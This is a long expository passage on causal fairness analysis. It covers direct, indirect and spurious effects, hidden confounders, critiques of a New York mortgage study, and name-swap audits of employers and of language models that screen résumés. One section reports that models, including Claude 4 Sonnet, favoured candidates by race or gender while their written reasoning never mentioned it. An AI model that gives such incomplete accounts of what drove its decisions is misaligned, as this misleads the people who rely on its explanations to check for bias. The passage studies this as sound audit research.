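Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, give the formulas, which use only averages and proportions that an analyst can calculate from the records:

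- direct effect = Σ_c Σ_m [E(Ŷ | A=1, m, c) − E(Ŷ | A=0, m, c)] × P(m | A=0, c) × P(c)
- indirect effect = Σ_c Σ_m E(Ŷ | A=0, m, c) × [P(m | A=1, c) − P(m | A=0, c)] × P(c)

For the lending example, where nothing is hidden, they give the correct direct effect of 5 points and indirect effect of 16.

The difficult term in the derivation is E[Ŷ(1, M(0))], the approval rate if the bank treated everyone as group 1 but everyone had the job they would have had in group 0. The records don't contain the jobs that people in group 1 would have had in group 0. The analyst rewrites the term using quantities that are in the records, in four steps, separately for each region.

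1. Sort applicants by the job status they would have in group 0, and average the approval rates they would get as members of group 1.
2. Assume that, within a region, this job status reveals nothing else about how the bank would treat them. This fails if jobs and approval have a hidden common cause.
3. Use the actual jobs of group 0 for the jobs everyone would have in that group. This fails if something hidden links group and jobs.
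4. Use the actual approval rate of group 1 members with a given job status for the rate everyone would get in that position. This fails if something hidden links the decision with either group or jobs.

These formulas do not give effects for individuals. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that, except in trivial cases, effects among people with particular mediator values are not identified, even if the analyst knows the whole graph and no variables are hidden. Counterfactual fairness requires those effects. For example, the rejected humanities applicant's chance of admission had she been a man came out at either 31% or 54%.

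### How a hidden factor creates a false direct effect

Suppose a different bank bases its decisions on savings, which are missing from the records an auditor receives. Half of each group has savings. The bank approves 70% of applicants with savings and 20% of those without, and it ignores group and job.

People with savings can also afford to wait for a better job. In group 0, 50% of people with savings have a stable job, compared with 10% of people without. In group 1, the figures are 90% and 50%. The bank approves 45% of each group, and the true direct and indirect effects are both zero. But the auditor, who cannot see savings, finds these approval rates:

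| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable job | 61.7% | 52.1% |
| No stable job | 37.9% | 28.3% |

Members of group 1 seem to face a penalty of 9.5 points whether or not they have a stable job. The formulas therefore give a direct effect of −9.5 points and an indirect effect of +9.5.

The reason is that a stable job is stronger evidence of savings in group 0, where such jobs are scarce. In that group, 83% of people with stable jobs have savings, compared with 64% in group 1. The groups therefore still differ in savings when we compare people with the same job status. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

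The same error can hide real discrimination. If the bank gave every member of group 1 a bonus of 9.5 points, people with the same job status would have equal approval rates in both groups, and the estimated direct effect would be zero. Savings don't differ between the groups, so comparing them would not reveal the problem.

If group membership did affect savings, the bank's use of savings would transmit an effect of group membership through a mediator that is not in the records, and the analysis would count at least part of that effect as direct. In a study of records, "direct" means only that the effect did not pass through any mediator the analyst listed.

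### People missing from the records

Records also leave out people who never received a decision. Suppose everyone in group 1 applies to the savings bank, but half of the people in group 0 without savings expect a refusal and don't apply. Two-thirds of the applicants from group 0 then have savings. The bank approves 53% of group 0's applicants and 45% of group 1's, although it treats everyone alike. If it gave group 1 a bonus of 8 points, the two rates would be almost equal, and comparing them would barely reveal the bonus.

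The law school applicant with a severe disability was a case of this kind. Records of criminal defendants raise the same concern because they contain only people the police arrested. If the police arrest members of one group on weaker grounds, defendants from that group may have behaved differently from other defendants who face the same charge.

If the file does not record the factor that kept some people from applying, an analyst cannot correct for their absence by adjusting for more of its columns. Someone has to collect information about the people who did not apply.

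### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

An analyst who doubts an assumption can drop it and calculate which effects remain possible. In the savings bank example, suppose the auditor still assumes that nothing hidden links group with jobs or approval, but allows any hidden common cause of jobs and approval. The records are compatible with every direct effect from −45 to +55 points, because the actual approval rate for group 0 is 45%, and the rate if everyone had the job they would have had in group 0 but the bank treated them as group 1 could be anything from 0% to 100%.

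*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) puts bounds on measures of counterfactual fairness. Its example is a score for the risk of reoffending, with prior offences as the mediator and birthplace as a confounder. Such bounds don't overstate what the records can establish, but as the savings bank example shows, they can be too wide to distinguish a fair bank from a very unfair one.

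In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst keeps the estimate and calculates how strong a hidden factor would have to be to change the conclusion. With the savings bank's pattern of jobs, the false direct effect is 0.19 times the number of points that savings add to the chance of approval. Savings add 50 points here, which produces the false penalty of 9.5 points. If a lending expert were confident that savings add no more than 20 points, savings could account for at most 3.8 points of the penalty, and the other 5.7 would need another explanation.

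Estimates of path effects depend on knowledge from outside the records, such as how much weight loan officers give to savings. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work showing that conclusions about causal fairness can be sensitive to assumptions about hidden factors. It adds that sensitivity analysis can identify which assumptions a result depends on but cannot determine what an institution may claim or do based on that result.

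### When an auditor can run the model

Much of this difficulty disappears if the auditor can run the model that makes the decision and the model uses only recorded inputs, because hidden factors can then affect the decision only through those inputs. The auditor can find the direct effect for group 0 by changing the group column for its actual members and rerunning the model.

The indirect effect still depends on which jobs those people would have had as members of group 1. To estimate that from records, the auditor has to assume that no unrecorded factor links group and jobs among people from the same region.

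This shortcut is not available for decisions by people or by a model whose inputs are secret, or for outcomes in the world, such as pay or reoffending. Most of the studies of mortgages and census incomes below involve these harder cases.

### Reoffending scores and census pay

COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, is hard to analyze because its developer has not published the model. The questionnaire has no question about race, so any direct effect of race that an analyst finds on the score presumably comes from answers missing from the court data. Such an effect could still be unfair, but it would not mean that the tool uses a defendant's race as an input.

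*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) examines the part of the COMPAS gap that race does not cause. White defendants' rate was 2.6 points (±0.4) lower than the estimated rate if everyone in the data were white. Age accounted for 2.2 of those points and sex for 0.4. An auditor who ignored age would therefore overstate the effect of race.

Plečko and Bareinboim also used the COMPAS data to test three methods for removing the demographic parity gap. One reweights the training data, another constrains the model during training, and the third adjusts predictions close to the cut-off. All three reduced the gap substantially, but the direct, indirect and spurious effects did not all disappear. Plečko and Bareinboim also prove that, for randomly chosen linear models, the most accurate linear predictor with no gap almost never has all three effects equal to zero.

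Their analysis of 2018 US census data concerns pay, which men received about $14,000 more of per year than women. Age, race and nationality were the confounders, and family status, education and job details were the mediators. The estimates were:

| Part of the pay gap | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | $9,980 | ± $1,049 |
| Indirect | $5,126 | ± $778 |
| Spurious | −$1,675 | ± $955 |

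These figures add up to $13,431, close to the whole gap, if the spurious effect narrowed it.

The margins cover only sampling error, and they would be just as narrow if an important variable were missing. For example, if the job details did not distinguish well-paid specialties from badly paid ones, pay differences between specialties would appear as a direct effect of sex. Plečko and Bareinboim interpret the $9,980 as evidence of disparate treatment, but the data support that interpretation only if the list of mediators is nearly complete.

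### The New York mortgage study

In March 2026, Duraimurugan Rajamanickam, who works at a New York credit union, published *Decomposing Discrimination*, a study of 89,465 applications for conventional home-purchase loans in New York State in 2022. White applicants submitted 82,721 of the applications and Black applicants submitted 6,744. Lenders denied 9.5% of the white applicants and 17.0% of the Black applicants, a gap of 7.5 percentage points.

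Rajamanickam treated features of the neighbourhood as confounders and estimated the effects from a random subsample of 30,000 applications. The total effect of race came out at 7.9 points:

| Path | Estimate, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| All financial mediators | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 |
| – debt relative to income | 2.4 | |
| – credit score | 1.6 | |
| – income | 1.4 | |
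| – loan relative to the home's value | 0.7 | |

The direct effect is only just distinguishable from zero, even before one considers whether the assumptions hold.

Rajamanickam accepts that unrecorded factors, such as inherited wealth and neighbourhood disinvestment, affect both applicants' finances and lenders' decisions. The study therefore estimates interventional effects instead of natural ones. A natural direct effect gives each applicant the finances they would have had if white. An interventional direct effect gives each applicant finances drawn at random from white applicants in similar neighbourhoods. According to the study, its formula for interventional effects works even if unrecorded factors affect both finances and denial.

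This is a mistake. Drawing finances at random removes the second step of the derivation above, which relied on the finances a particular person would have had. The fourth step remains, because the analyst still uses the denial rate of people who have certain finances to predict what would happen if others had them. The study's proof justifies this step by "consistency and positivity", but neither assumption rules out a hidden common cause.

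The savings bank is a counterexample. It meets the study's stated conditions, because no hidden factor links its applicants' group with their jobs or with approval. The bank ignores group, so the true interventional direct effect is zero, yet the formula gives −9.5 points. Interventional effects help when the protected attribute itself affects a common cause of the mediator and the decision, but only if the analyst has recorded that common cause.

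The direction of the error in the mortgage estimate is unclear. A hidden factor unrelated to race that worsened finances and made denial more likely would tend to hide direct discrimination, as savings did. If Black applicants had less inherited wealth than white applicants from similar neighbourhoods, and lenders considered that wealth, the estimated direct effect would tend to be too large. This second possibility would also violate an assumption the study keeps, that nothing hidden links race with the decision.

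Rajamanickam argues that the natural direct effect must be at least as large as the interventional one, which would make 1.9 points a conservative estimate of direct discrimination. The proof assumes that worse finances never reduce anyone's chance of denial, then applies Jensen's inequality, a result about averages of curved functions. But this assumption doesn't guarantee that the chance of denial, as a function of finances, curves in the direction the inequality requires.

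The interventional effect can be larger than the natural direct effect, so it is not a lower bound, even if more debt never helps anyone, as the study requires. Suppose race has no effect on debt. Half of applicants never have heavy debts, and lenders would deny them only if they were both Black and heavily indebted. The other half always have heavy debts, and lenders would deny them if they were either Black or heavily indebted. The first half always get loans and the second half never do, whatever their race, so the natural direct effect is zero. If debts were assigned at random, however, being Black would raise the chance of denial by 50 percentage points in each half, so the interventional effect is 50 points.

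The public data did not contain credit scores, so Rajamanickam inferred them from interest rates for approved loans and from the lender's stated reasons for denied ones. A reason for denial exists only after the lender has denied the loan, so the inferred score, used as a mediator, partly depends on the decision it is supposed to explain.

If a lender turned down a Black applicant because of race and gave poor credit history as the reason, the study could assign that applicant a low score. Some of the direct discrimination would then appear as an effect of credit. Rajamanickam calls this classical measurement error and says it probably makes the indirect effect look too small. But the error isn't classical, because it is related to the outcome. The path through credit accounts for 1.6 points, nearly as much as the direct effect, so the error could matter a great deal.

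**The sensitivity check.** The study reports an E-value, the smallest association that a hidden factor would need with both race and denial to explain away the direct effect. If R is the direct effect expressed as a ratio of denial rates, then

E-value = R + √(R × (R − 1)).

A hidden factor could explain the 1.9-point estimate if it were 1.68 times as common in one racial group as in the other and made denial 1.68 times as likely, a threshold the study describes as modest. At the lower end of the interval, where the direct effect is 0.1 points on top of a denial rate of 9.5%, the same formula gives a threshold of only about 1.1, so a very weak hidden factor would be enough to make the result compatible with no direct effect.

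Rajamanickam also trained a model to predict denials and found that SHAP attributed 0.8 points to race. Rajamanickam concludes that SHAP substantially understates direct discrimination, but 0.8 lies well inside the interval from 0.1 to 3.6, so these data do not show that it differs from the causal estimate. The SHAP figure also describes the newly trained model, while the causal estimate describes the lenders.

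The 7.5-point gap and the finding that most of the estimated effect is associated with recorded finances still stand. But the exact split into 1.9 and 6.1 points is not reliable enough to hold lenders responsible for one part and excuse them for the other.

### One dataset, several causal accounts

Some analysts use an algorithm to infer the causal graph from patterns of association in the data. Zanna and colleagues applied three such algorithms to the Adult census data, with income above $50,000 as the outcome. They looked for paths from race, sex, age and marital status to income in which every arrow had a definite direction.

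- The PC algorithm drew an arrow from sex to income, as well as indirect paths through marital status, working hours and other variables.
- GES, which scores whole graphs, also drew an arrow from sex to income but found no path from race.
- FCI found only one fully directed path, from marital status to income.

No path appeared in all three graphs, though two of the algorithms found a direct effect of sex. PC and GES assume that there are no hidden common causes, whereas FCI allows for them and leaves many directions unresolved. The graphs therefore differ largely because of the assumption that is hardest to check, and a majority vote among the algorithms would not settle the disagreement.

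Zanna and colleagues do not regard the three graphs as equally plausible. They recommend attaching a "Causal Card" to each fairness claim. The card lists the claim's assumptions and omissions and classes the claim as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. The idea is sensible, but they have not yet tested whether auditors would use the cards or managers would read them.

People who draw the graphs themselves disagree at least as much. Mahajan, in *CausalFairnessInAction*, broke down the gap between men and women in a logistic regression's predictions for the Adult data. Berarducci and colleagues broke down the gap in the recorded incomes, using two different graphs. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

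| Analysis | Confounders | Mediators | Gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahajan | Country | Education, occupation | 20.3 | 16.5 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Berarducci, first graph | Education | Hours | About 19 | About 16 | Positive | Positive |
| Berarducci, second graph | Relationship, country of origin | Hours, occupation | 17.4 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 16.8 |

Almost all of the gap is direct in the first two analyses and spurious in the third. Berarducci and colleagues conclude from their second graph that there is no substantial discrimination and that the gap comes mainly from relationship status.

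That conclusion is hard to accept, because the relationship column includes the categories "husband" and "wife", which would normally have to change if a person's sex changed. Relationship is therefore better treated as a mediator, or even as another record of sex, than as a confounder, in which case the 16.8 points would not be spurious.

The second graph also fails the overlap condition, because the records contain hardly any female husbands or male wives. The software must therefore estimate their incomes. It uses smoothing, which adds one imaginary observation for each possible value, so a category with no real people gets a 50% chance of low income. The near-zero effect of sex may come partly from these imaginary observations. Smoothing may also explain why the gap changed from about 19 points to 17.4, since the gap does not depend on the causal graph.

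The timing of events can settle some of these disagreements, such as by ruling out a graph in which marriage causes someone's sex. But whether education is a confounder or a mediator depends on how sex affects schooling, and no algorithm can determine that from a table that records only each person's final level of education.

### Software for causal audits

Several packages now do these calculations. Plečko and Bareinboim provide one for R, called faircause, with a procedure they call the Fairness Cookbook.

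1. Sort the columns into the protected attribute, confounders, mediators and outcome.
2. Choose which paths count as business necessities.
3. Estimate the direct effect and a 95% interval. If the interval excludes zero, report evidence of disparate treatment.
4. Do the same for the indirect and spurious effects, and report evidence of disparate impact for any that business necessity does not excuse.

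If users know of hidden links between the groups of variables, the procedure directs them to other methods before any testing begins. It cannot detect a link that nobody has thought of.

Mahajan's Python package also splits differences in error rates and checks counterfactual fairness. The error-rate split is reliable only if the model does not use mediators. When Mahajan removed the mediators from the Adult model, the model predicted low income for everyone, so there was no difference left to explain.

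A model that Mahajan trained on the COMPAS data rated Black defendants as high-risk at a rate 32.6 percentage points higher than white defendants. The package attributed 15.4 points of this gap to direct effects, 7.1 to indirect effects and 10.1 to spurious effects. These figures are for Mahajan's model, which had race as an input, and not for the commercial tool.

The results for law school data show why users should compare the package's outputs. White students' predicted grades were 0.978 higher than Black students', and the package classed nearly all of this difference as direct or indirect effects. Yet its measure of counterfactual fairness was 0.001, and Mahajan called the model fair to individuals. The graph has no confounders, so changing Black students' race to White should raise their predicted grades by an average of about 0.978. The two results seem incompatible, unless the package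 used different models to calculate them or the individual measure is not an average.

Berarducci and colleagues built FairMind, a web tool that calculates causal effects and describes them in a written report. The user uploads a dataset and lists the outcome, the protected attribute, the confounders and the mediators. A small GPT model writes the report from the results and is instructed to use only the supplied variables and numbers.

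They compared this with giving the language model alone the raw records of 395 school students and asking it to analyze sex and exam results. The model miscalculated the total effect, and its conclusion about study time, the mediator, was wrong. It also used 15,150 tokens (units of text), compared with 5,673 for the combined tool.

This was a single comparison, and a stronger model that could write and run code might well get the arithmetic right. The lists that the user supplies are a greater risk. The language model receives only the finished results, so a report based on the second Adult graph could read as fluently as one based on the first.

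When Berarducci and colleagues compared racial groups in the Adult data two at a time, the direct effects on income ranged from −12.6 to +3.0 points, with a simple average of −2.4. A report that gave only the average could mislead readers by hiding the largest difference and the fact that some differences were in the opposite direction.

### Data that would settle a disputed decomposition

The most useful evidence is often the file that the decision-maker saw. For the New York mortgages, that file would include the credit score at the time of application, the applicant's savings and employment history, and any notes by the loan officer. With these, an analyst could compare applicants who looked alike to the lender and would not need to infer credit from the reasons for denial. If software made the decision, access to the software would be even more useful.

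The file would not show whether race affected the applicants' finances. To determine that, an analyst needs data from earlier in the applicants' lives, such as parents' wealth, schooling and first jobs, recorded before the finances in dispute. Dates also help to establish what could have caused what. For example, Rajamanickam treats neighbourhood as a confounder but acknowledges that it may partly be a mediator. Knowing where applicants grew up and where they moved as adults would help to separate the two roles.

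To find out whether a mediator affects decisions, researchers can look for cases where chance changed it. Suppose a city had more applicants than places on a job programme and chose people by lottery. Winners and losers would have the same savings on average. If more winners had stable jobs but a bank approved both at the same rate, that would be good evidence that the bank did not respond to jobs. For the savings bank, such a lottery would show that the indirect effect of 9.5 points is false. The false direct effect would then disappear too, because the bank approves the two groups at the same rate.

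Resolving disputes over missing applicants requires records of enquiries, abandoned applications and people whom staff discouraged from applying. A survey of people who considered a loan but never applied could fill some of the gaps in these records.

No extra column in the Adult data could show who discriminated. The incomes in a census come from thousands of employers, each with its own way of setting pay, so a direct effect of sex is an average over all of them. To hold one employer responsible, an auditor would need that employer's records of applications, duties, performance and pay.

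## What substitution audits show

An auditor who lacks the right records can sometimes create them with a substitution audit. The auditor takes a job or loan application, changes only a signal of the protected attribute, such as the applicant's name, and compares the decisions. The applicants are usually fictitious, so the auditor knows everything in the file. The auditor assigns names to files at random, so no hidden factor can link the name with the applicant's other characteristics.

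### What a random swap identifies

Write S for the signal (1 or 0), x for everything else in the file, and Ŷ(s, x) for the chance of a favourable decision on a file with those contents. Because the researcher assigns S at random, the files with S = 1 and S = 0 have the same mix of other contents, apart from luck. The difference in average decisions is therefore

E[Ŷ | S = 1] − E[Ŷ | S = 0] = Σ_x [Ŷ(1, x) − Ŷ(0, x)] × P(x),

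where P(x) is the share of test files with contents x. Each bracket compares two decisions on the same file, so it is a controlled direct effect of the signal.

Suppose the bank in the lending example infers an applicant's group from the name. Swapping the name would reveal the 5 points that the bank's rule adds for group 1, but none of the 16 points that come through jobs, because the researcher gives both applicants the same job.

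The result also depends on which files the researcher writes. In the variant where the bank gave group 1 extra points for a stable job, the gap measured by a swap would be larger if more of the test applicants had stable jobs.

A swap detects any response to the name, whatever the motive. The savings bank ignored group, but group 1 appeared to face a penalty of 9.5 points because the auditor could not see savings. Suppose the bank could not see savings either and estimated them from group and job status. It would then approve people at exactly the rates that misled the auditor, and a swap would show a real penalty of 9.5 points, which would fall even on members of group 1 who had savings.

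### Field experiments on employers

The method comes from experiments on employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, randomly assigned white-sounding or African American-sounding names to nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés and sent them in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with African American-sounding names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, suggests that employers were either prejudiced or took race as a sign of lower productivity. As with the savings bank, swapping the names reveals the same gap in either case.

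The gap also depended on the quality of the résumé. According to a summary by the research centre J-PAL, better résumés brought 30% more callbacks for white names but no significant increase for Black names. If Bertrand and Mullainathan had sent only strong résumés, they would probably have found a larger gap.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to jobs at 108 of the largest US employers. Black names reduced the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points on average. The standard deviation of this gap across companies was 1.9 points, so a company one standard deviation above the average had a gap of 4 points, and one equally far below had almost none. The average gap between men and women was not statistically significant, but its standard deviation across companies was 2.7 points, so some companies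 favoured men and others women.

### Language models that screen résumés

An auditor can give a language model the same résumé under two different names, which would make a human employer suspicious. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used this approach to repeat Kline and colleagues' experiment with 14 models. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants for real entry-level jobs, with only the names differing within a pair, and decided whether to offer each applicant a phone interview.

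GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points, almost the same gap that Kline and colleagues found among employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most of the later models favoured women. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, although they tested only one model from the earlier generation.

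The averages do not show how often changing the name changed the decision. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 3.01-point gap, gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. About 2,180 of these pairs favoured the Black name and 1,460 favoured the white name. Some of the differences may have had nothing to do with race, because each swap also changes the particular name. An auditor could check this by swapping one white name for another and counting how many decisions change.

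The prompt can matter more than the choice of model. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, instructed models not to discriminate and found almost no gap by race or gender with simple prompts. When they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. With details about Meta in the prompt, three leading commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no. Asking them to reason first removed the gap, but it returned when they were also told to accept only the top 10%.

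In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found an advantage for men instead. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. All five gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

The results differ partly because estimating a salary is a different task from choosing whom to interview. The résumés also differed in wording as well as names and pronouns, with words like "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. Keita and colleagues tested the two influences separately, using four models and 300 résumés. When the descriptions were identical, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of the four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one acting as a senior expert.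 Male-coded wording raised it in every case. The overall gap therefore combines the effects of the applicant's apparent sex and the adjectives, and an employer would be responsible for both only if using the adjectives was also unfair.

### PopResume and the paths that a name swap leaves out

A name swap compares men and women with identical careers, but in real life their careers often differ, and a model's response to those differences also affects who gets hired. *PopResume* tests models on artificial résumés that preserve the differences. Its authors built them in four steps:

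1. Take workers aged 18 to 44 from the 2023 American Community Survey, with their sex, race, age, state and education.
2. Estimate each person's years of work experience using a second survey, which follows US households over time, and add random variation.
3. Draw a first name that fits the person's sex and age, and a surname that fits their race, from national records.
4. Write the résumé by fixed rules, so that wording does not vary for other reasons.

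The audit produced 60,884 résumés for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite scored them as text, from 0 to 100. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite scored them as images, with and without a computer-generated photograph of the applicant. Analysing sex and race separately for each occupation gave 120 evaluations.

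*PopResume* counts education and experience as qualifications, and name and state as proxies. This table gives some of the estimated effects of being male rather than female, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Model and occupation | Total | Direct | Through proxies | Through qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, software developers | −0.03 | −0.88 | −0.78 | +1.63 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite (text), accountants | +1.08 | +5.25 | −6.21 | +2.03 |
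| Llama-3.1-8B, schoolteachers | +0.98 | +0.09 | +0.05 | +0.83 |
| InternVL2-8B, construction labourers, no photo | +0.07 | +0.14 | −0.07 | +0.01 |
| InternVL2-8B, construction labourers, with photo | +7.16 | +7.36 | −0.39 | +0.19 |

In the first row, the total effect is close to zero because men's qualifications raised their scores by about as much as the other effects lowered them. A name swap would have missed the 1.63 points from qualifications and any response to the applicant's state. For the schoolteachers, almost all of the effect came through qualifications, so an employer who could justify using them would have a good defence.

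Qualifications and proxies both had significant effects in 53 of the 120 evaluations. In 6, the direct and indirect effects had opposite signs and left no clear total effect. The direct effect was significant in 49 of the 80 evaluations without photographs, which *PopResume* interprets as evidence that the model inferred the applicant's sex or race and used it.

That interpretation is doubtful. The text résumés do not state anyone's sex, so sex can affect the score only through the name, state, education and experience, all of which are listed as mediators. If the analysis held these exactly fixed, the direct effect would be zero. The estimated effect is nonzero because the analysis groups the mediators into broad categories. First names, for example, become male-typical, female-typical or neutral, and seven levels of education become three. Any response to finer details can then appear as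 a direct effect. Few men have female-typical names, so the estimates also rely on little data. For accountants, the analysis may have split what is mostly a single response to names into two large opposing effects.

The results with photographs are more convincing. A photograph shows the applicant's apparent sex and is not on the list of mediators, so a response to it counts as direct. Adding photographs raised the direct effect for construction labourers from 0.14 to 7.36 points in InternVL2-8B. The direct effect grew noticeably in 8 of 20 such comparisons, which could not have been detected by swapping names.

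Anyone can run these models, so a simpler test is possible. An auditor could swap the names on the same résumés to measure the response to names without grouping them. The auditor could then measure the response to qualifications by giving a woman's résumé the education and experience of men of the same age and race. Attributing the difference in qualifications to sex would still require the causal assumptions discussed earlier. The sample also contains only people already working in each occupation, so it omits women whom discrimination kept from becoming software developers.

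### Resetting the protected inputs of a scoring system

Some hiring software scores applicants from columns of data, which makes substitution easier. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes resetting each applicant's protected attributes and close proxies to the values of an advantaged group, then running the software again. The difference between the two scores measures the influence of those inputs, and the audit flags any decision that changes. In one example, an applicant was rejected with a score of 28.1 but would have advanced with a score of 66.3 after the reset.

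Barach had no access to commercial hiring software, so he tested the method on his own logistic regressions, one trained on the Adult census data and one on COMPAS. In the Adult model, the reset changed 8.0% of decisions, but only 0.9% were rejections that became acceptances, and the rest were acceptances that became rejections. This is odd if the reset gives everyone the most favourable values, and suggests that some attribute the audit treated as a disadvantage was raising scores. The choice of baseline therefore needs checking before anyone relies on the flags.

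Barach also reversed all the flagged decisions to see how much the gap would shrink. Women's rate of favourable decisions rose from 8% of men's rate to 45%. Much of the remaining gap came through education and working hours, which the audit had classed as merit and left unchanged. Barach describes the method as a test of the model rather than a causal account of the world.

### Stated reasons and measured responses

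A language model's explanation of its decision can omit an effect of race or gender that a swap reveals. Karvonen and Marks checked this with Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. They read the model's reasoning for the 63 résumés on which changing the demographic signal had reversed the decision, and none of it mentioned race or gender. They also searched the explanations of three other models with significant gaps and found no mention of either.

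Some of the 63 decisions may have changed by chance, because language models can give different answers to the same request. But chance is unlikely to explain an average gap of 10 points, so the reasoning must have left out something that affected at least some decisions. An employer therefore cannot show that a model ignores race by pointing to explanations that never mention it.

Explanations can also show bias. In their explanations, the models tested by Keita and colleagues used more words about warmth and fewer about agency for women than for men. These differences mostly followed the adjectives that the researchers had put in the résumés, and changing only the name, title and pronouns rarely had a significant effect. Without that comparison, a reader could have blamed the models for stereotypes that were already in the résumés.

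### What else a name can signal

A name may also suggest someone's education, income or citizenship, as Keita and colleagues note. If employers respond to the social class they infer from a name, the measured response to race will include their response to class. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers in their study were inferring class from names, but this may not hold for other names, employers or models. Using many names from each group, with different class associations, reduces this problem.

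A signal can also be too weak to show the full effect of group membership. Suppose that 90% of loan officers take one name to belong to group 1, but 20% also take the other name to belong to it. If the bank adds 5 points for group 1, the gap between the names would be only (0.9 − 0.2) × 5 = 3.5 points. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group that each résumé was meant to represent. The models recognised the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, the Native American versions 48% of the time and the white versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. Comparing the Black and white versions was therefore closer to comparing a Black applicant with one whose race was unclear.

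Stronger signals of an applicant's group can also change their apparent qualifications. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) adds awards or organisational roles that hint at the applicant's group and are relevant to the job. Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni network from one of two historically Black colleges or two mostly white universities. Models favoured applicants linked to the Black colleges, but differences in prestige or subject might explain this.

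Karvonen and Marks offer some evidence against that explanation. They located patterns in the models' internal activity that distinguished race and gender in a separate set of texts, and shifted those patterns to a neutral midpoint. This greatly reduced the gaps between colleges and between names, which suggests that the models were inferring race from the college. The evidence is not conclusive, because such a pattern can also carry related information. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) make this point about similar methods in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*.

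Researchers who run laboratory audits also have to guess how employers use these models. Gao and colleagues gave every model the same short instruction and asked about one applicant at a time. A real system might rank hundreds of applicants, include a long job description and pass its results to a recruiter. Karvonen and Marks found that a company description alone was enough to create a gap, so an audit of a bare model is weak evidence about a product built on it. The auditor needs to test the product itself, with the employer's settings.

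### A swap in the text and a change in a life

Anderson and colleagues create two kinds of counterfactual record. One changes only the protected attribute, and the other also changes the entries that a small language model predicts would have been different as a result. The second kind is closer to Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness, but it is only as reliable as the language model's predictions about cause and effect.

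In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) start from Kusner and colleagues' definition but use the first kind of change. They write two prompts that differ only in the race or gender of the person described, and require the model's answers to be alike in substance and tone. They call this counterfactual invariance.

The two car insurers discussed earlier show that passing the invariance test is neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness. The insurer that priced by car alone was not counterfactually fair, but it would pass the test because changing the race on the form would not affect its price. The insurer with the rule x − a was counterfactually fair but would fail the test.

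Invariance is still a reasonable aim for many requests, but Demir and colleagues found that ordinary training reduces it. They fine-tuned a small model on 10,000 prompts with no people in them, then trained it to produce answers that a separate reward model scored highly. Its answers became more helpful, but the differences between groups grew, partly because the reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person.

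The most successful remedy tested takes the answers to both prompts, changes the demographic words so that all the answers refer to the same person, and scores them under the same prompt. During training, it penalises any difference between the two sets' average scores. This slowed the growth of the differences but did not prevent it. Another remedy, which trained the model to choose the same next word for both prompts, did well on yes-or-no tests but added demographic remarks to longer answers, which an audit that asks only for a yes or no would miss.

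Demir and colleagues want the model to ignore race and gender only in some cases. They labelled about 2,500 pairs of prompts by whether the answers should be the same, should differ, or could reasonably do either. They acknowledge that people may dispute these labels, much as people dispute which causal paths are fair.

Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, let the user choose which causal paths to remove. In their example, an analyst asks a model to generate the education, employment and salary of a 40-year-old woman. The analyst wants to remove the direct effects of sex on employment and salary but keep any effect through education. Training the model so that its output doesn't change when the sex in the prompt is swapped would remove both, because the model also has to generate her education. Swapping sex therefore measures a direct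 effect on a complete résumé, but when the model has to fill in the person's education and career, it measures the total effect in the world the model generates.

### Disputes that a swap can settle

A substitution audit is most useful when a decision-maker denies responding to race or sex at all. If an employer treats applications differently depending on the names randomly assigned to them, it cannot reply that one group of applicants was better qualified in ways the researchers didn't record. It can still argue that the names signalled something other than race or sex, and researchers can test this by repeating the audit with other names and signals.

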